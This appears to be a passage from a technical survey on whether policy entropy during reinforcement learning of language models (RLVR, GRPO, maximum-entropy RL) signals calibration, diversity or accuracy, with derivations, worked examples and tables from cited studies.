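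Haarnoja and colleagues justify the entropy term by its effect on learning. The policy explores more widely while still abandoning clearly bad options. It also keeps several good solutions instead of settling on one, and gives equal probability to actions that look equally good. The randomness mainly helps training. When the researchers tested a refined version of the method in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), they removed the randomness by always taking the policy's average action.

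Petrenko and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. They argue that a policy that narrows early around the solutions its base model already preferred will neglect correct but less likely ones. In their experiments, a run's cumulative entropy up to a checkpoint correlated positively with test accuracy. Runs whose entropy diverged only in the last steps of training had nearly the same accuracy. This fits the exploration view, because entropy seems to help through what the policy tries during training. It also suggests that a late fall in entropy could raise confidence without changing accuracy, but they did not measure calibration.

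The framework began as a way to predict behaviour. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) set out to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using recordings of 25 drivers over more than 100,000 miles. Many distributions over routes would match the drivers' average use of motorways, side streets and turns. The method uses the one with the highest entropy, because it adds no preference beyond those the data require. In this distribution, routes with equal reward have equal probability, and a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) extended the principle to settings where information arrives over time.

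Ziebart and colleagues fitted the taxi model's probabilities to data by choosing the reward weights that made the recorded trips most likely. Later algorithms such as soft actor-critic keep the exponential form but take the reward as given. They have no recorded frequencies to match, so nothing in their objective makes a probability of 0.8 correspond to being right 80% of the time.

### Deriving the optimal policy

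Consider one decision. Let Q_a be the expected total reward after action a, including any later entropy bonuses, and let p_a be the probability the policy gives to that action. The policy maximises:

Σ p_a Q_a − α Σ p_a log p_a

Now define a candidate distribution p*_a = exp(Q_a/α) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(Q_a/α) over all actions. Taking logarithms gives Q_a = α log p*_a + α log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives:

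α log Z − α Σ p_a log(p_a / p*_a)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between p and p*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore p*, whose probabilities are proportional to exp(Q/α). Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the same result with α set to 1 by working backwards from the last step of a task.

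The ratio of two actions' probabilities is exp((Q_a − Q_b)/α), where α is the temperature, so the entropy of the optimal policy depends only on the gaps between rewards, divided by α. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, but doubling every reward has the same effect as halving α. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that the scale of the reward does not matter in ordinary reinforcement learning, but in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning the temperature has to compensate for it. If an engineer awards ten points instead of one for a correct answer and leaves α unchanged, the policy will have lower entropy even though the questions are no easier.

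The bonus also does not depend on correctness during training. Levine shows that the entropy term changes the policy gradient only by subtracting the log-probability of the sampled action from that action's reward. With α at 0.001, a token sampled at probability 0.01 earns an extra 0.0046 and a token sampled at 0.9 earns an extra 0.0001, whether or not either token leads to the right answer.

### Why no single temperature calibrates every question

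Suppose a model cannot tell apart the questions in a group, each with the same two possible answers, and the first answer is right for 70% of them. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected rewards are 0.7 and 0.3, a gap of 0.4. If α is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the first answer a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.4/0.1)) = 0.98. Its entropy is 0.09 nats, compared with 0.61 nats for a calibrated policy.

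To find the temperature that calibrates this group, set the ratio of the two probabilities to 0.7/0.3. Then 0.4/α = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, so α = 0.472. If the first answer is right for 90% of the questions, the gap is 0.8 and the logarithm is 2.197, so α has to be 0.364. The table gives the policy's confidence in the better answer for four such groups:

| How often the better answer is right | α that calibrates | Confidence at α = 0.1 | Confidence at α = 0.364 | Confidence at α = 0.472 |
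|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.498 | 0.731 | 0.568 | 0.553 |
| 0.70 | 0.472 | 0.982 | 0.750 | 0.700 |
| 0.90 | 0.364 | above 0.999 | 0.900 | 0.845 |
| 0.99 | 0.213 | above 0.999 | 0.937 | 0.889 |

No single temperature α calibrates the policy on a whole training set, because the questions vary in difficulty. A value that calibrates it on the 70% group makes it underconfident on easier questions, and a value that calibrates it on the 90% group makes it overconfident on harder ones. The calibrating value approaches 0.5 when the two answers are almost equally good and falls towards zero as the better answer becomes certain.

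Although entropy gives the wrong chance of being right in this example, it would still rank the groups correctly by difficulty at any fixed α, because confidence in the table rises with accuracy. But this depends on the policy having learned the true expected rewards. If it overestimates the reward of a wrong answer, it will choose that answer with low entropy.

Haarnoja and colleagues wanted a policy to explore where the best action is unclear and to act almost deterministically where it is obvious. The right amount of randomness also varies across tasks and changes as the policy improves. Their algorithm therefore sets a minimum for average entropy and adjusts α to meet it, while letting entropy vary between individual situations. With such a controller, the logged average mostly reflects the target the engineer chose. Jin and colleagues' adaptive bonus likewise kept a language model's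 entropy close to its target.

Standard GRPO has no entropy bonus, so α is zero and the optimal policy always gives the better answer. During training, entropy partly reflects how far the model has moved towards that policy. The formula exp(Q/α) describes the optimal policy, so it cannot predict how entropy changes during an ordinary run.

A reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that an answer is right would calibrate every question at once when α is 1, because exp(Q/α) then equals that probability. For the 70% group, the rewards are −0.357 and −1.204, which give probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. The same rule gives 0.90 and 0.10 for the 90% group. But setting such a reward requires knowing the probabilities in advance. The checkers used in RLVR only test whether an answer is right, and averaging their results gives a probability, not its logarithm.

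### Probabilities that look like beliefs

Readers can easily mistake the policy's probabilities for the agent's beliefs, partly because Levine uses probabilistic inference to derive the optimal policy as a posterior distribution. He adds a yes-or-no variable to each step for whether that step is optimal, and he defines the probability of "yes" as the exponential of the reward. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each action conditional on "yes" at every step, and these probabilities make up the maximum-entropy policy.

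O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, reject that interpretation. They show that this posterior generally has no close relation to the probability that an action is the best one, given what the agent has seen. In their example, an agent chooses among several actions. The first gives a reward of 1. The second is the only one whose reward is unknown, and it is equally likely to be 2 or −2. All the others give slightly less than 1, so they can never be best.

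In a case with ten actions and α set to 1, the first two actions each have a 50% chance of being best, and the other eight each give a reward of 0.99. The maximum-entropy policy gives the second action a probability of only 0.04 because its expected reward is zero. The first action gets 0.11, and the remaining 0.85 goes to the eight actions already known not to be the best.

The entropy of this policy hardly changes when the agent learns which action is best. Before the agent tries the second action, the policy's entropy is 2.28 nats, while the agent's uncertainty about which action is best is 0.69 nats. One trial removes that uncertainty, but recomputing the policy with the new information lowers its entropy only to 2.23 nats if the reward was 2, or 2.22 nats if it was −2. Most of the entropy comes from eight actions with nearly equal rewards, much as the entropy of a long derivation can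 come from interchangeable wordings.

O'Donoghue and colleagues contrast this with Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is best. In their example, an agent using Thompson sampling would choose the first two actions equally often and never choose the others, so the spread of its choices would show its uncertainty. They acknowledge that maximum-entropy methods perform well on many problems where exploration is not the main difficulty, but they object to reading the policy's spread as a measure of the agent's uncertainty.

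### Staying close to a reference model

Many recipes for training language models use a different penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually the model before training. The objective is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. Levine notes that a preference for some actions over others can be folded into the reward, and this gives the solution quickly. The penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus with α = β and an extra reward of β × log(reference probability). Substituting into exp(Q/α) gives a policy proportional to:

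reference probability × exp(reward/β)

With a binary reward, this multiplies the probability of every correct response by exp(1/β) before normalisation and leaves the wrong ones unchanged, so the odds of a correct response grow by the same factor. With β at 0.5, the factor is 7.39. If the reference model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7, the odds rise from 2.33 to 17.2 and the probability to 0.945. With β at 0.01, the factor is about 10⁴³, so the starting odds hardly matter.

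In this solution, entropy can rise or fall as the model improves. With two possible answers, entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.21 nats if the correct one starts at probability 0.7. If the correct one starts at 0.1, its probability rises to 0.45 and entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats. The solution multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so a correct derivation that was four times as likely as another before training is still four times as likely at the optimum, whereas the basic policy gradient widens such ratios.

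The calculation is different for questions the model cannot tell apart. If the first answer is right for 70% of them, training multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(0.4/β). If the reference model is calibrated, confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.78 at β = 1, 0.84 at β = 0.5 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. The trained policy is overconfident at every value of β. As β shrinks, entropy falls and overconfidence grows, so lower entropy does signal greater overconfidence in this setting, as the first view holds.

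That conclusion depends on where the model starts. Suppose the reference model is underconfident and gives the first answer a probability of 0.6. Training with β at 0.905 raises the probability to 0.70, which is calibrated, and lowers entropy from 0.67 to 0.61 nats. With the same β, a reference model that starts at the calibrated 0.70 becomes overconfident at 0.78, and its entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.52 nats. Entropy falls in both cases, but calibration improves only in the first.

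### What the robustness theorem guarantees

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that a policy trained with maximum-entropy RL keeps a certain level of reward when an adversary alters the task within limits. This guarantee does not show that entropy protects against unjustified certainty in general.

The first theorem concerns changes to the reward. In one of the paper's examples, a policy chooses between two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. With α = 1, the maximum-entropy policy chooses the better action with probability 0.731 and gets an average reward of 1.73, while a deterministic policy gets 2. An adversary who knows the policy can then change the rewards, as long as the sum of exp(old reward − new reward) over the actions does not exceed exp(ε). With ε = 1, the adversary can cut the deterministic policy's reward from 2 to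 1 by changing the reward for the only action it uses. The maximum-entropy policy uses both actions, so the adversary has to divide the allowed change between them and can lower the average only to 1.31. Compared with the deterministic policy, the maximum-entropy policy gets 0.27 less in the original task and 0.31 more in the worst case.

In this example, there is no doubt that the first action has the higher reward. The policy sometimes takes the second only to guard against changes in the reward, so its 0.731 probability of taking the first action is not the probability that the first action is better.

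The second theorem covers changes in how the environment responds to actions. It requires training on a more pessimistic reward, which includes the logarithm of the original reward and a term for the environment's randomness. Eysenbach and Levine also prove that the adversary's budget, which measures the range of changes the guarantee covers, is at least as large as the policy's entropy.

Their experiments on robot tasks support the theory. In a simulated peg-insertion task, both ordinary and maximum-entropy policies almost always succeeded when the researchers moved the hole slightly. When they moved it 1.5 or 2 centimetres to the worst possible place, only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded, and with larger shifts neither did. In another task, the researchers knocked a puck off course during an attempt, and only the policy with the largest entropy coefficient handled the bigger disturbances.

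Eysenbach and Levine note that robustness appears only with a fairly large entropy coefficient, and that the pessimistic reward is hard to compute when some parts of the environment are more random than others. They also note that their set of permitted changes differs from those used in other work on robustness, so the guarantee may not carry over. The second theorem matters little for a language model that only writes text, because the environment just appends each chosen token. It is more relevant to agents that call external tools, whose responses can change.

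Most importantly for calibration, both theorems give a lower bound on the reward a policy will earn and place no condition on how often an answer given with probability 0.9 is right. A fall in entropy shrinks the range of changes that the guarantee is known to cover, but does not prove that the policy has become fragile.

### Comparing entropy with log loss

Entropy cannot measure calibration on its own because its formula contains only the model's probabilities. Log loss uses the same probabilities but also depends on what turns out to be true. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, averaged over questions. Suppose a model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.9 on every question. Its entropy is 0.325 nats whatever its accuracy, but its log loss varies:

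| Accuracy | Entropy | Log loss | Log loss − entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.325 | 0.149 | −0.176 |
| 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.984 | +0.659 |

At an accuracy of 0.60, for instance, log loss is 0.6 × 0.105 + 0.4 × 2.303 = 0.984. With two answers, the difference in the last column equals (confidence − accuracy) × log(confidence / (1 − confidence)). The difference is positive when the model is overconfident, negative when it is underconfident and zero when confidence matches accuracy.

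Entropy calibration applies this comparison to whole texts. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated if its entropy over the text it generates equals its log loss on text that people wrote. They derive this definition from ordinary calibration by replacing right-or-wrong scoring with log loss, which suits open-ended text better, and by comparing overall averages instead of checking each level of confidence separately.

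Comparing average entropy with average log loss can miss calibration errors that cancel out. Suppose half of a model's answers have confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, and the other half have confidence 0.7 and accuracy 0.96. Both averages are then 0.47 nats, so the model looks calibrated, although its ECE is 0.18. Cao and colleagues chose to compare averages for simplicity and suggest that grouping inputs by entropy would probably work too.

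They tested models from four families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, on continuing Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems. Each test used 5,000 examples, and the models wrote up to 1,024 tokens. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, had entropy well above their log loss. Their log loss stayed flat or fell slightly through a text, but the entropy of their own writing kept rising. The researchers attribute the rise to accumulating errors: a model that writes a strange token has to continue from it, and its next predictions become less certain.

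Larger models were not much better on ordinary prose. On the two prose datasets, the gap shrank roughly in proportion to model size raised to the power −0.05, while on code the power was about −0.3. Cao and colleagues calculate that with a power of −0.10, cutting the error tenfold would take 10 billion times as much data. They link the difference between prose and code to rare words, which are more common in prose. In a simplified model where any token seen only once in training derails the text, performance improves more slowly on data with more rare tokens.

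Instruction tuning lowered entropy and raised log loss, and in the largest models entropy ended up below log loss. Sampling at temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 had the same two effects. Llama 3 was an exception. Instruction tuning appeared to increase its calibration error, but the researchers suspect unresolved problems with the models' tokenizer configuration, which others had also had trouble with.

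These results suggest that an entropy alarm should account for where a model's entropy starts. A base model whose entropy is too high becomes better calibrated as entropy falls towards log loss, and becomes overconfident only if entropy falls further. An alarm triggered by any fall would therefore go off while calibration was still improving. The very low-entropy samples that Cao and colleagues examined were either repetitive or copied word for word from the training data. A passage describing an episode of the television series *The Office* had an entropy of 0.068 nats, and high confidence about how a text continues is justified when the model has memorised it.

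The study compares finished models using human writing as the standard, so it does not directly test reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Training can raise a model's log loss on human text just by changing its style, even if its answers improve. A comparison suited to RLVR would use the probability of the known correct answer, as in the table above. Like ECE, this requires questions with known answers, so it takes more work than logging entropy.

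Cao and colleagues also prove that a procedure can lower entropy without raising log loss if it can predict how uncertain the rest of a text will be after each possible next token. The procedure makes tokens that lead to uncertain continuations less likely, which brings entropy close to log loss. It is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every position, but the proof still shows that a fall in entropy alone is not evidence that the model's predictions have gotten worse.

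### Whether a correlation is enough

Supporters of the first view can accept this mathematics and still defend entropy as a warning signal, because the signal only has to work under the conditions in which engineers use it. Most engineers repeat similar runs with the same base model, reward scale and algorithm, so many of the factors that can make entropy and calibration diverge in theory, such as a different α or reward scale, stay fixed. Under the KL penalty, a model that starts out calibrated becomes steadily more overconfident as its entropy falls, so in that case lower entropy should correlate with greater overconfidence.

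This reply is sound within limits, but it makes the dispute empirical, and the evidence so far gives it limited support. Petrenko and colleagues related entropy to accuracy, not to calibration, and Jin and colleagues found correlations between entropy and accuracy that were positive on some tasks and negative on others.

The correlation is also most likely to break when a warning would be most useful. Changing the base model, the mix of questions or the entropy bonus alters both the relation between entropy and confidence and the risk of miscalibration. To check whether the old relation still holds, an engineer has to compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on questions with known answers at a few checkpoints. The entropy curve can then help to estimate what happened between those checkpoints, provided that nothing else in the training setup changes.

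## The view that entropy informs only once it is broken down

In RLVR, the program that sets the reward marks every training response right or wrong, which supplies some of the known answers that such a check needs. An engineer can therefore compute entropy separately for right and wrong responses with almost no extra computation. Supporters of a middle view recommend breakdowns of this kind. They agree that a fall in the logged average is ambiguous, but they think this is because the average combines several kinds of uncertainty. A model can improve by losing one kind and get worse by losing another.

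### Splitting entropy by outcome

Yu and colleagues derive the main decomposition for sequence entropy. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p. The probability of any particular correct response is then p times its probability among the correct responses, and the probability of any particular wrong response is 1 − p times its probability among the wrong ones. Taking minus the logarithm turns each product into a sum, and averaging over all responses gives:

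sequence entropy = h(p) + p × (entropy among correct responses) + (1 − p) × (entropy among wrong responses)

The term h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the response will be correct. It peaks at 0.69 nats when p is 0.5 and is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails.

Suppose half of a model's responses to a problem are correct, with an entropy of 2 nats among the correct ones and 3 nats among the wrong ones. The total is 0.69 + 1.00 + 1.50 = 3.19 nats. Three different changes would each reduce it to 2.43:

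| Situation | Success rate | Entropy among correct | Entropy among wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.19 |
| More responses are correct | 0.9 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.43 |
| Correct responses become more alike | 0.5 | 0.46 | 3.00 | 2.43 |
| Wrong responses become more alike | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.46 | 2.43 |

When the success rate rises to 0.9, the model is learning. When the correct responses become more alike, the model loses diversity. An entropy of 2 nats corresponds to 7.4 equally likely responses, and 0.46 nats to only 1.6. When the wrong responses become more alike, the model may be repeating the same mistakes more consistently, which would raise agreement between samples without raising accuracy. This third change is the most likely to make the model overconfident, although the wrong responses may have become alike only in their wording.

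The logged average splits in a similar way but has no h(p) term. If the system averages within each response first, the logged value is p times the average for correct responses plus (1 − p) times the average for wrong ones. If correct responses average 0.2 nats per token and wrong ones 0.4, raising the success rate p from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the logged value from 0.30 to 0.22, even though the model is no more certain within either kind of response.

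Two correct responses can differ in method or only in wording, so Yu and colleagues split the entropy among correct responses again, into the entropy over solution strategies and the average entropy within each strategy. Suppose a model has four strategies for a problem and writes each in two ways, with all eight responses equally likely. The entropy is 2.08 nats. It falls to 1.39 whether the model keeps all four strategies but settles on one wording for each, or keeps both wordings but drops two strategies. They reserve the term mode collapse for a large loss of strategies. They count only solutions with valid reasoning, since a faulty derivation can still reach a correct final answer.

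### Testing the breakdown on six algorithms

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 8,000 problems with six RLVR algorithms, changing only the training objective. The algorithms were GRPO, DAPO (a GRPO variant that includes Clip-Higher), EP-GRPO (which weights the advantages by entropy), GTPO (which limits increases in entropy), and Cui and colleagues' KL-Cov and Clip-Cov, which both restrain the tokens with the highest covariance. In the table, accuracy is the average over five mathematics tests, and pass@64 is for MATH500 alone. The last column for each model size gives the effective number of correct strategies as a percentage of its value before training. This effective number is the exponential of the entropy over strategies.

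| Algorithm | 3B accuracy | 3B Pass@64 | 3B strategies kept | 7B accuracy | 7B Pass@64 | 7B strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.05 | 92.8 | 100 | 19.53 | 94.8 | 100 |
| GRPO | 24.43 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 31.69 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 24.38 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 33.44 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 27.75 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 28.56 | – | 93.5 |
| KL-Cov | 23.35 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 35.72 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
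| EP-GRPO | 22.78 | 93.2 | 99.9 | 30.97 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 24.03 | 85.6 | 83.7 | 31.37 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

The algorithms' accuracy rankings did not follow their entropy. Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy at 3B with one of the lowest final entropies, while KL-Cov, which kept more entropy late in training, ranked fifth at 3B and first at 7B. GTPO's entropy fell almost to zero in the first quarter of the run, yet its MATH500 accuracy rose from 48.6% to 61.0% at 3B and from 36.0% to 71.0% at 7B.

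Some of this disorder is probably due to chance. Yu and colleagues ran each algorithm once, on one model family. The two AIME tests have 30 problems each, so one problem on either test changes a model's five-test average by 0.67 points, and five of the six averages at 3B are within 1.7 points of each other. The experiment rules out a strong and consistent relation between entropy and accuracy, but a weak one could easily have gone unnoticed.

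The difference between right and wrong responses was more consistent, with wrong responses having higher token entropy in all 12 trained models. Hard questions produce more wrong responses, so the researchers repeated the comparison within single questions, using the 40 to 57 questions per model that had at least eight responses of each kind. The difference remained in all 12 models, and the confidence intervals excluded equality in all except two GTPO models.

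One reason for this view is that a model's entropy rises after it makes a mistake. *ACPO* (2026) pairs correct and incorrect solutions to the same competition problems and marks the first substantive error in each incorrect one. Entropy is similar in both solutions up to that error, then rises in the incorrect solutions while staying comparatively low in the correct ones.

Much of the early fall in entropy may come from the model making fewer errors. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, tracked correct and incorrect responses separately while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. In the early stage, when accuracy rose quickly, entropy fell much faster in incorrect responses than in correct ones. It fell most steeply in tokens unrelated to the task, including fragments of garbled text. Over the same steps, the model produced fewer badly formatted answers,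 repeated itself less and mixed languages less often.

A wrong response can have high average entropy and still include passages where the model is confidently wrong, so splitting entropy by outcome is not enough to find them. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) describes an experiment that restarted incorrect responses partway through and had the model continue them. Responses restarted from low-entropy stretches tended to stay wrong. Low-entropy positions in wrong responses also contained more words that signal a conclusion, such as "finally" and "confirm".

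Yu and colleagues also checked the covariance law against the actual change in logits between successive checkpoints. It gave the right sign for the change in entropy in 42 of 44 cases, and the median error in the size of the change was 12.7%. This supports the suspicion that Jin and colleagues' weak correlations came from using advantages in place of the actual logit changes. But the calculation needs both checkpoints, so it can explain a change in entropy only afterwards. It also does not show whether the model lost errors or useful strategies.

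In one run, Clip-Cov on the 7B model, the MATH500 score stood at 60.8% after 3,600 steps, but 400 steps later it was only 0.2%, and it never recovered. Over the same interval, responses grew until they reached the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because almost every response failed, most advantages were zero, which left little training signal. The fault is directly visible in response length and the share of boxed answers, but not in an entropy curve. Yu and colleagues recommend logging such measures and reward variance alongside entropy.

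### Losing solutions while accuracy rises

All the trained models in Yu and colleagues' study lost some variety in their correct strategies, but most lost little, with the effective number of strategies falling by between 0.1% and 16.3%. Models that kept more strategies generally had higher Pass@64, with rank correlations of 0.81 across six algorithms at 3B and 1.00 across five at 7B. The researchers call this association exploratory. At 3B, four of the six algorithms still had a higher Pass@64 than the untrained model, so losing a little variety is not necessarily harmful.

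Judging whether two derivations use the same strategy is difficult, and this study relied on an automatic grouping that people had audited. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid this problem by using tasks where a program can identify the solution as well as check it. In graph colouring, for instance, different valid colourings count as different solutions. They measure diversity as the probability that two correct responses to the same problem give different solutions. Unlike a count of distinct correct solutions, this probability does not rise merely because the model is right more often.

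They compared Qwen2.5-3B before and after training on five kinds of task, with three training objectives and five random seeds. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons, while accuracy held steady or improved. Diversity fell most in Python programming, where the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, but only 22 after training with one of the objectives. The repeated seeds make this stronger evidence of narrowing than Yu and colleagues' single runs. Smaller models, including one from the Falcon family, showed the same pattern.

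The policy gradient causes this narrowing because it increasingly favours whichever correct response is already more common. d'Aliberti and colleagues add that the loss is hard to reverse, because as a solution becomes rare, its chance of appearing in a batch and its expected contribution to the update both approach zero. Their remedy stores one correct example of every solution the model has found and trains on all of them equally. This raised both accuracy and diversity, so accuracy can improve without the narrowing.

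Narrowing can also leave a model unable to solve questions that it once solved occasionally. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, gave models thousands of attempts per question and recorded which questions each solved at least once. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model with an unusually long RLVR run, solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. On a task of counting animals' legs, the first version of ProRL solved 28% of questions in one attempt and the starting model 4%. With 1,024 attempts, ProRL reached 30% and the starting model 40%. With this many attempts, lucky guesses and checker errors are also more likely to count as successes, so the starting model may never have really been able to solve some of the lost questions.

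Longer training may undo part of the narrowing. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified policy that chooses among a few tokens. Training first favours the rewarded tokens that the policy already samples often. As their probabilities level off, a rarer token with a higher reward can start to gain probability. Because this mechanism depends on the rarer token having a higher reward, it does not help a rare solution that earns the same reward as the common one.

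### A minority of uncertain tokens

Entropy can also be broken down by position, since the model is nearly certain of many tokens in a response. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* examines more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% had more than 0.672. The half with the lowest entropy therefore adds less than 0.005 nats to the average, while the top fifth adds at least 0.13. The most uncertain tokens, which the paper calls forking tokens, were often words that redirect or connect an argument, such as "wait", "however" and "suppose". The least uncertain were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

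Training mostly acts on the positions that were uncertain from the start. In a DAPO run on Qwen3-14B, of the 20% of positions where the final model had the highest entropy, more than 86% were also in the base model's top 20%. Using only the updates from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy gave the 32-billion-parameter model an average accuracy of 70.7% on six mathematics tests, compared with 66.6% using every token. The advantage was 3.0 points for the 14B model and 0.5 for the 8B model. Training only on the other 80% of tokens made performance much worse.

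This is good evidence that uncertain tokens matter for learning, but high entropy does not reliably identify the points where a model chooses between lines of reasoning. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) finds that the top 1% of tokens by entropy are mostly formatting symbols and routine terms such as "sqrt", while "Wait" and "Perhaps" are among the tokens with the lowest probability. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives examples of high entropy where the model is only choosing between near-equivalents, such as "company" and "company's". It tests whether a token marks a real choice between lines of reasoning by replacing it, letting the model finish several times and checking whether the results change.

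False forks also have a mathematical cause. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a distribution with one dominant token and a long, flat tail has high entropy even though the next token is hardly in doubt. If one token has probability 0.7 and a thousand others share the remaining 0.3 equally, the entropy is 2.68 nats, almost four times that of an even choice between two tokens. The paper proposes using the difference between the two highest probabilities instead, which is 0.70 for the long-tailed distribution and zero for the even choice.

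Average entropy can fall while extreme uncertainty becomes more common. Skywork AI's *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes this in GRPO training of a 38-billion-parameter model that reasons about images. Between steps 140 and 220, average entropy declined steadily as the reward rose, but the share of tokens with an entropy above 6.8 nats increased. The company suggests that these tokens may reflect more exploration or harder examples. However, 6.8 nats is the entropy of an even choice among about 900 tokens, while a choice between two or three lines of reasoning would have an entropy closer to 1 nat. Some of these tokens may therefore mark places where the model could no longer predict a sensible continuation.

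Skywork AI found it more useful to track entropy only where the model starts a new step of reasoning with words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". Higher entropy at these positions correlated with better accuracy on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, and the company used this measure to choose which checkpoint to keep. Its explanation is that when a model merely imitates the style of reasoning, the text it writes after "Wait" is already predictable. The evidence comes from one training project and concerns accuracy, not calibration.

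### Token entropy and answer entropy

Wu and colleagues broke uncertainty down in another way, by comparing token entropy with the entropy of final answers. They sampled 32 responses per question on five mathematics tests and counted how often each final answer appeared. Answer entropy is zero if all 32 responses agree and 0.69 nats if they split evenly between two answers. The table gives the averages before and after RLVR.

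| Model after training | Accuracy (%) | Token entropy (nats) | Answer entropy (nats) | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5 → 65.4 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 10,422 → 6,479 |
| AceReason-7B | 69.2 → 75.2 | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 7,745 → 6,995 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2 → 74.7 | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 7,745 → 10,096 |
| AceReason-14B | 75.4 → 79.6 | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 | 6,755 → 8,697 |
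| DAPO-32B | 43.0 → 61.3 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 1,426 → 4,989 |

Answer entropy fell in all five models on every test. Token entropy fell in three but rose in ProRL-1.5B and DAPO-32B. Both recipes raise the upper clipping limit, which on its own increased entropy in Jin and colleagues' experiment. Someone who watched only token entropy would have concluded that these two models had become less certain, although their answers had become far more consistent.

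The chain rule explains how both can happen at once. A response determines its final answer, so sequence entropy equals answer entropy plus the average entropy among responses that share an answer. Suppose that before training, a model reaches four answers equally often, each by a single derivation. Answer entropy and sequence entropy are then both 1.39 nats. After training, the model always gives the same answer but reaches it by 16 equally likely derivations, so answer entropy is zero and sequence entropy is 2.77 nats. If every response has ten tokens, average token entropy has doubled from 0.14 to 0.28 nats.

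Changes in response length further complicate the comparison. Multiplying average token entropy by response length gives a rough total per response. For ProRL, this total falls from about 4,600 to 3,400 nats even though average token entropy rises, because the responses become much shorter. For DAPO-32B, the total rises more than fivefold, from about 260 to 1,450 nats, so length cannot explain why token entropy diverges from answer entropy.

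Skywork-OR1-7B and AceReason-7B started from the same model, which makes them easier to compare. Skywork's token entropy is lower, at 0.16 nats against 0.23, but its answer entropy is slightly higher, at 0.54 against 0.50. The same ordering holds on all five tests. Skywork's responses are longer, and roughly multiplying token entropy by response length gives almost equal totals of about 1,600 nats for the two models. The apparent difference in certainty thus comes largely from dividing by length.

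Token entropy can also rise because of choices that have little effect on the answer. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, divide the vocabulary into connectives and formatting on one side and content on the other. If s is the probability that the next token is a connective or formatting token, then:

token entropy = h(s) + s × (entropy among connectives and formatting) + (1 − s) × (entropy among content tokens)

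Suppose a model is equally likely to write a connective or continue with content. It has four equally likely connectives to choose from and is certain what the content would be, so the token entropy is 0.69 + 0.5 × 1.39 = 1.39 nats. At another position, the model is certain to write a number but evenly divided between "12" and "7", so the entropy is 0.69 nats. The first position has twice the entropy, although the model is unsure which number to write only at the second.

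Papamichalis and Ruane prove that the choice among connectives can make final answers more varied only if it influences the content that follows. It sometimes does, since a model that writes "Wait" may go on to revise its work. In a distilled reasoning model, they found that the choice of connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the next content token, so an engineer cannot just leave connectives out when calculating average entropy. They also show that a reward for correct formatting can lower measured entropy without reducing how widely the model explores content.

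### Concentrated answers can be justified

Low answer entropy means that a model's samples agree, which is a sign of overconfidence only if the answers are wrong too often. In an extreme case reported by d'Aliberti and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave eight answers to each of 128 graph-colouring problems. All 1,024 answers were correct, and 95.1% of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical, so the model showed little diversity but was not overconfident.

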